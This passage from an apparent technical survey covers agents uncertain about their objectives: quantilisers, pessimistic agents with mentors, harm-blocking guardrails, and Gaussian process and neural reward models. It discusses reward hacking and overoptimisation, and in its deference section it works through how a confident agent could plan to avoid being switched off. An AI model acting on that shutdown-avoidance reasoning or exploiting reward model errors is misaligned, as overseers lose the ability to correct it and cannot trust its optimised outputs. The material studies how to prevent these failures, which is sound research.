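The argument requires that plans like X exist. Objectives with a high posterior probability all explain the same human choices, so they should agree about many plans. Demski thinks this overlap might support a better guarantee but is not enough by itself. The objectives are least likely to agree about unfamiliar plans, on which the agent has no feedback.

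Demski accepts the Bayesian argument that maximising expected utility is the best response to uncertainty only when the prior is correct or exactly matches the designers' own uncertainty, and does not expect anyone to program such a prior. An agent could learn from experience that its highest estimates tend to be too high and lower them accordingly, but this would not help with extreme plans that it has rarely or never tried.

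### When losses are steep

Armstrong replied that the true objective needs a weight above one half only if its value rises roughly in proportion to resources. Human values may be fragile, so that losing one essential thing ruins the rest. Suppose X scores −3 under the true objective instead of 0. X's weighted average is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the agent picks Y.

With a weight of 20%, this works if X's true score is below −0.5, but with a weight of 1%, the score must be below −29. Armstrong also has to assume that the wrong objectives do not give Y equally large losses. A universal prior includes objectives that do, and nothing in its construction makes them less probable than human values.

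In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong builds steep losses into the objectives. Some variables add value in proportion to their size (v₁), some are necessary for anything else to matter (v₂), and some are disastrous if they become negative (v₃):

U = ( Σ v₁ ) × Π H(v₂) − Σ e^(−v₃)

H is 1 if the variable is positive and 0 if it is negative. The agent does not know which candidate variables matter, so it averages over the possibilities. If 10 of 100 candidates are necessary, letting one of them become negative reduces the expected value of the first term by 10%. If 10 of 100 candidates are potentially disastrous, letting one of them fall to −10 causes an expected loss of about 0.1 × e¹⁰, or 2,200.

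The agent will avoid that second loss even if the true number of dangerous variables is 5 or 20, so the designers can be imprecise about such numbers, but they must choose carefully which variables to include and which group each belongs to. An objective that mentions only economic output and human survival gives the agent no reason to care whether people are happy. A universal prior would include any computable variable that the designers forgot, but it would not specify which losses should be steep.

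### Utilities without a common unit

These calculations assume that a utility of 1 means the same under every objective. Doubling all of an objective's utilities doesn't change how it ranks plans, but it doubles its influence on the average. If the true objective's scores in the table were multiplied by five, they would be 0 and 3.5, and Y would have the higher average, 1.26 to 0.8.

Human feedback only partly supplies the missing unit. Even under the Boltzmann model with a known β, we can infer the size of utility differences only between options people have faced. An objective can fit all their choices and still assign an enormous utility to a plan nobody has considered.

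de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved how serious this can be for an agent with a single, known utility function and a universal prior over environments. He assumed that a program can find histories that guarantee a utility above any given number. The expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined.

The proof uses the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. As n grows, this number repeatedly exceeds every computable function of n. The prior has a computable lower limit on each environment's probability, so some environments have utilities that grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge to a finite value. If utility is unbounded below as well as above, expected utility is undefined for every policy, and the agent has no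 basis for comparing policies.

An average over objectives can fail in the same way. A program that assigns a plan the utility 2^(2^k) has to specify k, which takes at most about 2 log₂ k bits. For k = 10, about seven extra bits raise the utility to 2^1,024. The program that returns the negative of this number is hardly longer, so the average over all such programs has no definite value.

Bounding every utility between 0 and 1 prevents this, but it can also undo Armstrong's reply. If the true objective ranges from −3 to 1, rescaling changes its value for X from −3 to 0 and its value for Y from 0.7 to 0.925. The averages are then 0.8 for X and 0.745 for Y, so the agent picks X again. Fragile values therefore protect people only if the designer lets the true objective have a wider range than its rivals.

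Another option is to give every objective the same standard deviation over some reference set of plans. If an objective scores almost all plans equally but gives one in 10,000 a much lower score, that drop is then 100 standard deviations. This gives fragile values more weight, but it does the same for a strange objective that gives one rare plan a very high score. A plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being drawn from the reference set can score as much as a million standard deviations above the mean, so the agent would have reason to look for very unusual plans.

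The agent could also avoid averaging. One comment on Demski's essay suggests a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates for each theory negotiate. If the delegates maximised the product of their utilities, each raised to the power of its theory's probability, X would score 0 and Y 0.7. Multiplying an objective's utilities by a constant would not change this result. With a universal prior, however, every plan gets a utility of zero from some program, so every product would be zero. The designer would first have to decide which objectives to include.

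### Conservative rules as Bayesian averages

A more direct way to protect the true objective is to judge each plan by its lowest score under any objective. X would score 0 and Y would score 0.7. This rule also requires a limited set of objectives, and Armstrong shows that it can lead to bad behavior even then. If one necessary variable is already negative, the agent would give up almost everything else of value for a tiny chance of making it positive.

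Armstrong argues more broadly that designers should use such a rule only if they have a reason to expect it to work better than averaging, and that they could then include that reason in the average. If they prefer the minimum because some losses are catastrophic, they can give those losses a larger penalty and still let the agent weigh small risks against large benefits. Armstrong admits that he has not fully proved this, and that people may overestimate their ability to write down all their preferences.

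A comment on the essay gives a case that is harder to rewrite. An opponent places landmines to maximize the chance that a vehicle hits one. If the opponent can mine one of two roads and can predict the driver's choice, any fixed choice leads to a mine, while tossing a coin keeps the risk at 50%. A Bayesian who thinks both roads are equally dangerous is indifferent between them, so has no particular reason to toss the coin. Demski likewise argues that protection against adversaries seems to require random choices.

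### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser makes such random choices. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, describes it as an error-tolerant alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. The designers choose a base distribution P over actions, such as the actions people would ordinarily take. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition in which actions tied at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to P.

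No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under P. For any cost c that is never negative, this gives

E[ c under the quantiliser ] ≤ E[ c under P ] / q

If one in a million ordinary actions is disastrous and q is 1%, the quantiliser's chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. This bound holds even if the designers do not know which actions are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but also asks how anyone would estimate the expected harm or choose an acceptable level of risk.

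The bound weakens when a disaster requires several steps. If the agent quantilises separately at each of ten steps with q = 1%, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 100¹⁰ times as probable as under P. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designers then need a base distribution over plans.

Everitt and colleagues adapted the method to corrupted rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose that at most k of n states are corrupt and that high rewards are common. At least (1 − δ)n states then pass the threshold, and at most k of these are worthless. With the best choice of δ, the average regret per step is at most

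1 − ( 1 − √(k/n) )²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. For ten states of which two may be corrupt, it is 0.69, compared with 0.9 for the Bayesian agents that settle on a single state.

Randomness helps here because corrupt states tend to be the ones that look best, but the agent needs to randomise over states rather than actions. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a single action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. An agent that sometimes picks a random action will usually end up in the corrupt state, while a quantiliser that picks randomly between the two states reaches each half of the time. They also describe a version for environments in which the agent cannot stay in one place, but it is impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy.

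### When the base distribution is an imitation

A quantiliser is only as safe as its base distribution. Designers who cannot write down what a trusted person would do might train a Bayesian model to predict it, and use that model as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach for a related method, which limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's policy from the base policy.

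They prove that with a universal prior, the limit constrains the agent very little after something unprecedented happens. For every hypothesis about the trusted person, there is another that makes the same predictions until a certain event and then predicts that the person will pursue near-maximal reward. If the second hypothesis takes Δ more bits to describe, it has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, and no data from before the event can change that. The agent can therefore switch to a reward-seeking policy after the event while adding only about Δ bits of divergence. Those bits describe the event, the utility function and the target level of utility, all of which may be simple.

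More training data helps very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

If Δ is 60 bits, a lifetime limit of 100 bits allows the switch, and even a limit of six bits allows it with 10% probability. A quantiliser with q = 1% is stricter, since it can make the switch at most 100 times as probable as the imitation does. Cohen and colleagues also found that a reinforcement learning agent kept close to the language model Mixtral-8x7B exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and as a remedy they propose an imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree.

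### Pessimism about unprecedented events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the worst-case rule to a limited set of world models. The agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a fixed share of the total, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these models is highest. In the table, a 95% share would include all three objectives and lead to Y, while a 75% share would leave out the true one and lead to X.

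Such an agent would rarely explore, so it has a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior. The mentor chooses the action if the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

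Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let μ be the true environment, w its prior weight and β′ the share of the posterior that the agent considers. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β′) / (c w)

The constant c is the prior weight of a twin of μ divided by the prior weight of μ. The twin makes the same predictions as μ until E happens, after which it never gives reward again. The ratio of their weights therefore stays at c until E happens. If the twin is in the set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids it or calls the mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of twin to trap AIXI in a bad policy, but here the mentor can still lead the agent out.

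The necessary pessimism can be extreme. If w is 2^−20 and c is 2^−10, keeping the probability below 1% requires a share within about 10^−11 of one. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the weight of μ rises before the agent takes over. If that weight reaches one half, the share has to be within about 5 × 10^−6 of one.

The designers do not have to describe the disaster they fear, which is a considerable advantage over hand-written rules. But the same caution makes the agent avoid unprecedented benefits, and the theorem does not cover kinds of harm that have already occurred.

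### Bounds on the probability of harm

An agent can also use caution only to veto actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm. A theory is plausible if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable theories. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains in this set, so the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is never below the true probability.

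A small prior weight on the true theory makes the guardrail very cautious. If that weight is 1/1,441 and δ = 1%, α has to be below 7 × 10^−6. Even if the leading theory has half of the posterior, the set could then contain about 100,000 theories, any one of which can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, whose rewards depended on a hidden list of ten binary features. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to one, it seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the predicted harm over the posterior, so the experiment supports the idea of a guardrail more than it supports the worst-case rule.

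The set also helps when harm might go unrecorded. If α is small enough, both "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" stay in the set until the recording fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the system that would supply such predictions in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training it to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language, without ever rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. The training data distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x", so that the system treats people's statements as evidence rather than facts. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and prove that training is unlikely to produce one if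 such predictors are rare and nothing in the training favours them.

This addresses goals that might arise inside the predictor. It does not cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data. It also measures harm by the posterior rather than by the truth, so if the posterior gives a real danger too little probability, an accurate predictor will too.

### Fully updated deference

People could also correct a bad choice by switching the agent off. An agent that is uncertain about its objective has a reason to allow this, but that reason weakens as the agent learns.

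Suppose an agent considers three objectives equally probable. It can achieve a utility of 0.9 under whichever objective it pursues, but 0 under the others. Without the agent, people can achieve 0.6 under the true objective. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, acting on that guess has an expected utility of 0.9p. At p = 1/3 this is 0.3, which is less than 0.6, so the agent prefers people to take over. If p rose to 0.95, it would be 0.855, and the agent would prefer to keep running.

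The agent can anticipate this. If it expects to reach 95% by watching people for a while, then a plan to avoid the switch, learn and act later is already worth 0.855 while p is still 1/3. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty leads to deference only while people know something that the agent cannot find out more easily by itself. If the agent could learn nothing more from observation, it would treat the average of the remaining objectives as a fixed goal.

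The example assumes that people would have to manage alone after switching the agent off. In practice they could repair and restart it, or build a better one, which makes deference more attractive. If they could achieve 0.9 that way, the agent would have little reason to resist.

Defenders of uncertain objectives question whether resisting shutdown would be a mistake. If the agent is right that shutdown would be worse under the true objective, people should want it to keep running. If it is wrong, either its prior excluded the true objective or its beliefs are inaccurate, and these are separate faults. The standard illustration of the problem has the first fault, because it gives the true human objective a probability of zero. A universal prior would in theory fix this if the objective is computable.

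The objection to this defence is that many researchers want an off switch precisely because they expect the prior to be misspecified or the data to be insufficient. If uncertainty makes the agent defer only when the agent would eventually have learned the right objective anyway, uncertainty cannot replace a learning method that finds that objective given unlimited data. Finding such a method for human behaviour is Christiano's easy goal inference problem. Uncertainty could still be useful for a limited period, while the agent has much to learn and people can improve its model of human mistakes.

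A universal prior does not settle this dispute, because an agent can give the true objective some weight and still become almost certain of a wrong one. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure of a wrong objective when people try to switch it off. If they are ten times as likely to try this when the agent is wrong as when it is right, the agent is still 99% sure afterwards. It estimates that continuing is worth 0.89, compared with 0.6 for letting people take over. The agent would prefer to be switched off only if people were about 500 times as likely to try it when the agent is wrong.

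## Gaussian processes and neural reward models as broad priors

All of these choice rules need a computable posterior, so designers cannot use the exact universal prior. In practice they put a prior on functions instead of programs. The older approach uses Gaussian processes, which have formulas for both the best estimate of a reward and the uncertainty around it. The newer approach uses neural networks, which can handle inputs as complex as text but have no such formulas.

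### A prior over smooth reward functions

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The designer describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, and chooses a kernel, which specifies how closely the utilities of two options are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel

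k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ² )

where ℓ is a length scale. Options much closer together than ℓ have almost the same utility, and options much further apart are almost independent. Before any data arrive, the utility of every option has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the agent learns the exact utilities r of a few options. Let K be the table of kernel values between those options, and k(x) the list of kernel values between them and a new option x. The utility of x then has

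mean = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ r

variance = 1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

For example, a travel assistant might use departure time as its only feature, with a length scale of two hours. Its data put the value to the user at 1 for the nine o'clock train and 0.4 for the noon train.

| Departure | Expected utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 9:00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10:00 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 12:00 | 0.40 | 0 |
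| 14:00 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 16:00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 23:00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The assistant is fairly sure about ten o'clock because that time lies between two known trains. The data have almost no influence on its estimate for four in the afternoon, so it is about as uncertain about that time as it was at the start.

People usually give comparisons instead of exact utilities. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, assume that a person adds an independent, normally distributed error to each of the two utilities and picks the option with the higher result. The probability of preferring a to b is then

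P(a over b | u) = Φ( (u(a) − u(b)) / √2 σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ the size of the errors. This S-shaped curve is very similar to that of the Boltzmann model. With this likelihood, the posterior is no longer exactly normal. Chu and Ghahramani therefore find the most probable utilities and fit a normal distribution around them, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls off there. This is called a Laplace approximation. They prove that the search for the peak is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck at a lower peak.

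The assistant's uncertainty also affects its predictions about future answers. With σ = 0.2, it assigns a probability of 83% to the user preferring the nine o'clock train to the four o'clock one. If it ignored its uncertainty about the later train and used only the expected utilities, that probability would be 99.98%.

The number of steps in the calculation grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, from about a billion for 1,000 options to about 10¹⁸ for a million. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who cannot tell similar options apart or who have several conflicting utilities, and provides a software library for such models.

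### Simulated drivers and a golfing robot

Early work in robotics mostly assumed that a reward is a weighted sum of features. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the sum with a Gaussian process learned from noisy demonstrations. The algorithm also learns a weight for each feature in the kernel, so it can identify irrelevant features.

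One of their test worlds was a 32 by 32 grid containing coloured objects. Cells close to the first colour had a negative reward, or a positive one if they were also close to the second colour. All other colours were distractions. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the algorithm consistently learned rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. It still did well when the researchers added more distracting colours.

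In another test, people demonstrated driving on a simulated motorway. They had to go as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. A weighted sum of speed and distance cannot express a speed limit that applies only near the police. The Gaussian process recovered the intended reward more accurately than earlier methods, and its advantage in simulated demonstrations was largest on new roads. Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and they expected older methods to do about as well as the Gaussian process when someone already knows the right features.

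Their algorithm discarded most of the information about uncertainty that a Gaussian process provides, because it used the posterior mean as the reward and treated the variance as zero. They suggested that later versions could avoid situations where the reward is uncertain or ask the expert for demonstrations in them.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used the doubt to choose questions. Their robot shows a person two movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair with the highest value of

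H(answer) − E[ H(answer | u) ]

where H is the uncertainty of the answer in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would find the question easy. If both movements are identical, each term is one bit and the question is worth nothing.

In a test of this approach, ten people taught a robot a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 questions per method, the Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of new answers correctly, compared with 62% for both a weighted sum with chosen questions and a Gaussian process with random questions. People rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 for the first method, 3.4 for the weighted sum and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random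 questions.

The weighted sum did badly because its best shot is always at the edge of what the robot can do, while a person's favourite target may be in the middle. The accuracy figures are imprecise because each person answered only five test questions. The method also needs a small number of hand-designed features, and Bıyık and colleagues consider it unrealistic to use the full record of a movement as input.

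### How many answers a smooth reward needs

Statisticians have worked out how quickly a Gaussian process learns an unknown function. Let d be the number of features and β the smoothness of the function, roughly how many times it can be differentiated. van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, show that if the prior has the same smoothness as the truth, the typical error after n noisy measurements shrinks in proportion to

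n^(−β/(2β + d))

This is the minimax rate, so no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of this smoothness. The agent needs 2^(2 + d/β) times as much data to halve the error.

| Number of features | Data needed to halve the error, β = 2 | Data needed to halve the error, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 8 times |
| 50 | 134 million times | 128 times |
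| 100 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times | 4,096 times |

With many features, learning is practical only if the reward is very smooth or depends on just a few of them. The slow rate of learning is a worst case. An agent that discovers which features matter, as Levine and colleagues' algorithm tries to do, may learn much faster.

A poor match between the prior and the truth slows learning further. The next table shows how much the error falls with a thousand times more data when d = 1 and β = 2.

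| Smoothness that the prior assumes | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 (correct) | 16 times |
| 4 | 4.6 times |
| Infinite (squared exponential, fixed ℓ), from 1,000 to a million measurements | 1.7 times |

These figures come from upper bounds on the error. Castillo (2008), in *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors*, proved lower bounds of the same kind, which show that such mismatches slow learning. *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) explains that, in general, the speed of learning depends on how much prior probability lies near the true function.

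The designer doesn't need to know the smoothness in advance. *Adaptive Bayesian estimation using a Gaussian random field with inverse Gamma bandwidth* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2009) also puts a prior on the length scale. The posterior then converges at the best possible rate for every smoothness, up to a logarithmic factor. This also holds for yes-or-no data, which is closer to what people provide when they compare options.

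All these results assume that the features lie in a bounded region, and they weight the error in each part of that region by how often the data come from there. They therefore do not guarantee that the agent is right about kinds of options that people have never judged.

### What the kernel rules out

With enough data, a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel can learn any continuous function of its features on a bounded region. It is therefore a very broad prior in one sense, but it can still be as narrow as a short list of objectives.

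The kernel depends only on the features. If the travel assistant describes trains by price, duration and departure time, two trains that match on all three have the same utility under every function in the prior. If only one of them has a sleeping car, the assistant gives zero probability to the objective that prefers it for that reason. A Gaussian process would not have helped the household robot of Bobu and colleagues either, because the robot's features left out the distance to the table.

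A kernel can also make an ordinary rule extremely improbable. Suppose the user refuses all trains before eight, so that utility falls by 1 between 8:01 and 7:59. With a length scale of two hours, the difference in utility between these two trains has a prior standard deviation of 0.017. A drop of at least 1 is therefore a 60-standard-deviation event, with a prior probability of about 10^−784, which corresponds to about 2,600 bits. In the earlier example with invented program lengths, adding the same rule to an objective took five bits.

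Shortening the length scale to two minutes would make such a drop ordinary. But the assistant could then infer almost nothing about a train at ten past nine from the utility of the nine o'clock train. Levine and colleagues address this with a kernel that stretches one part of a feature's range, so that the reward can change quickly there and slowly elsewhere. This works if the designer expects such a threshold.

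The kernel also determines how uncertain the agent is far from the data. The assistant gives the utility of the 23:00 train a standard deviation of 1 because the designer chose that number. If the train would in fact leave the user stranded overnight, at a utility of −30, the prior gives that value almost no probability. A Gaussian process rightly becomes less certain away from the data, but with a badly chosen kernel it can still be far too confident.

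### The prior in an untrained network

A neural reward model for a language model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, so nobody has to choose features by hand. Developers train it on pairs of answers, usually with the Boltzmann formula for two options, known in this field as the Bradley-Terry model. Training produces one setting of the network's weights and therefore one reward function.

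The network still implies a prior. Setting its weights at random before training gives a random function, and some functions come up far more often than others. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this distribution over functions can become a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the network's architecture.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this prior for functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network and recorded which function each setting produced. They estimated each function's complexity, K, from how well its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. A function's probability fell with K, roughly as 2^−K, much as it does under a universal prior.

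The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally probable. If the preference for simplicity were slightly weaker, so that each function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be 256 times as probable as those with 20 bits.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simplicity by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and one chosen at random would do no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. The network with the stronger preference did much better on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. Ordinary training of these small networks also found functions with roughly the probabilities that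 Bayes' rule predicts.

The same pattern appeared on two standard image datasets, although the researchers could not calculate the full posterior for networks that large. They also expect that much of the recent success of large language models comes from the training process rather than from the initial bias toward simplicity. The results therefore make it plausible that a neural reward model starts from something like a universal prior, but they do not establish this for models trained on human preferences. The network's architecture serves as the reference machine, and a network of fixed size cannot run long programs.

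A preference for simplicity can also favour the wrong reward. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple rule that seems to solve one probably relies on a superficial pattern in the training data. It proposes first training a small network to detect such shortcuts. For reward models, "longer answers are better" is a likely shortcut, because it is simple and often agrees with people's choices.

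### Approximating the posterior over networks

Exact Bayesian updating over billions of weights is impossible, so researchers use cheaper substitutes:

- An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. The spread of their scores serves as a measure of doubt.
- Dropout switches off random parts of one network. Repeating the calculation with different parts switched off gives a range of scores, whose width depends partly on how many parts the designer chooses to switch off.
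- A Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. A network's posterior can have many separate peaks, unlike the posterior that Chu and Ghahramani approximate, and this method describes only one of them.
- Last-layer methods keep most of the network fixed and put a posterior only on the weights that turn its internal features into a score.

Last-layer methods take little compute, but they cannot represent uncertainty about the features themselves. Suppose a network has a single feature for how helpful an answer looks, and the weight on that feature has a prior variance of 1. The agent has seen 100 ratings, each with a noise variance of 1, of answers whose feature value is 1. The posterior standard deviation of the predicted reward for such an answer is about 0.1. A polished but false answer with the same feature value gets the same standard deviation, even if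 the training data contained nothing like it.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes Bayesian reward models that use a posterior over weights to penalise uncertain scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead accounts for this uncertainty when training the language model, estimating it with an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

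### Overoptimisation and shared errors

The main practical test for these methods is whether a reward model remains a good guide when a language model optimises it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller reward models on its judgements. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This setup let them measure the true objective without collecting more human judgements, but people may differ from a reward model in ways that another reward model would not.

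*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of this curve, based on how much the proxy reward differs from the gold reward. It also offers one for why combining several reward models helps.

Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that using an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the language model was trained to maximise the lowest score in the ensemble or was penalised when the members' scores disagreed. Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Reward models that shared the same pretraining tended to make the same mistakes, which a language model could then exploit. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better, but they take much more compute to produce.

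The earlier example of an agent that picks the best of 1,000 plans shows why shared errors matter. Values and errors each had a variance of one. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all members of an ensemble, and the agent uses the average of their scores.

| Scores the agent uses | True value of the winning plan |
|---|---|
| One model | 2.29 |
| Average of 5 models with independent errors | 2.96 |
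| Average of 5 models with half the error variance shared | 2.56 |
| Average of unlimited models with half the error variance shared | 2.65 |

Adding more members to the ensemble soon stops helping. The spread of their scores also does not reveal the error they share, because that error moves every score in the same direction.

This also limits methods that penalise uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) considers a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Such a system is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers, so the paper's method subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. Suppose a good answer scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and a bad, unusual one scores 2.6 with an uncertainty of 1.0. Subtracting the uncertainty once leaves the good answer ahead, 1.8 to 1.6. But if every model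 in an ensemble makes the same mistake about the bad answer, its measured uncertainty might be only 0.3, and it wins with 2.3. The penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high for answers that are unusual in ways that affect the reward.

### A Bayesian reward model for language models

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to stop the reward model from learning shortcuts in the first place. Their network describes each answer by a list of non-negative factors θ, and the reward is the sum of these factors multiplied by non-negative weights Φ that are the same for all answers:

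r = θᵀΦ

The priors on both favour values close to zero, so a factor has to improve the predictions noticeably to keep its influence. Training fits an approximate posterior by rewarding accurate predictions of human choices and penalising distance from the prior. Multiplying that penalty by c has the same effect as tempering the likelihood with an exponent of 1/c.

The posterior covers the factors and their weights, but not the large language model that produces the factors. Last-layer methods also leave out uncertainty about that part of the network.

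The table shows accuracy for a two-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. RewardBench is a standard collection of test comparisons. InfoRM is a competing method that compresses the network's features to remove irrelevant information.

| Method | New comparisons, 40,000 | RewardBench, 40,000 | New comparisons, 400,000 | RewardBench, 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8% | 64.5% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
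| Ensemble | 69.9% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 71.2% | 76.2% | 72.7% |
| Bayesian non-negative model | 74.2% | 72.5% | 77.0% | 73.2% |

The Bayesian model clearly beats the ordinary one, while the ensemble barely improves on it. But InfoRM comes close to the Bayesian model, so much of the improvement may come from removing irrelevant features rather than from representing uncertainty. A strong existing reward model with eight billion parameters also gained much less, improving only from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench.

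The method helps most when feedback is scarce or unreliable. With 1,000 comparisons, it did about as well on RewardBench as the ordinary model did with 20,000. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the training labels, it did about as well as the ordinary model did with 10% to 20% corrupted.

Duan and colleagues also tested for the length shortcut on RM-Bench, which has a difficult section where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 for the ordinary model to 0.12 for their Bayesian model. The ordinary model chose the better answer in only 33.6% of the difficult cases, worse than chance. The overall results imply about 36% for the Bayesian model, so removing most of the correlation with length was far from enough to make its judgements reliable.

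To test for reward hacking, they had a system choose the best of several answers. They report that the ordinary reward model led to reward hacking as selection became stronger, while their model stayed in line with a gold reward. They also used their reward model to train two language models. One model's average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge and skill rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, and the other's rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%. These averages, recalculated from the individual scores, show smaller gains than the 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points the paper states. Most of the first model's gain came from a single trivia test, and general benchmarks are at best an indirect measure of reward hacking.

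Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of their judgements and the original's in 31%. This is encouraging for the training as a whole, but it does not show how much the Bayesian part contributed, because the trained model was compared with the untrained one rather than with one trained using an ordinary reward model.

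### Flexibility without the guarantees

The practical methods keep much of the flexibility of a broad prior. A Gaussian process can learn thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum cannot express, and a neural reward model can learn from text without a list of features. Both can therefore avoid many of the errors that come from considering only a small set of hypotheses.

Gaussian processes and neural reward models do not keep the guarantee that the true objective has nonzero probability. A Gaussian process excludes any objective that depends on something its features omit. A neural reward model that reads only a prompt and an answer must give the same prompt and answer the same score whether or not the answer's claims are true. Even if some setting of the weights represents the right reward, training may never find it, and an ensemble or a Laplace approximation may leave it out. Later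 feedback then cannot restore it.

A Gaussian process also becomes less certain far from its training data, by an amount that depends on its kernel, but a neural approximation may not. An unfamiliar answer can produce familiar internal features, or lead every member of an ensemble to make the same mistake. Accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench does not test whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar answers, since a model can rank most ordinary answers correctly and still be confidently wrong about the unusual ones that optimisation finds.
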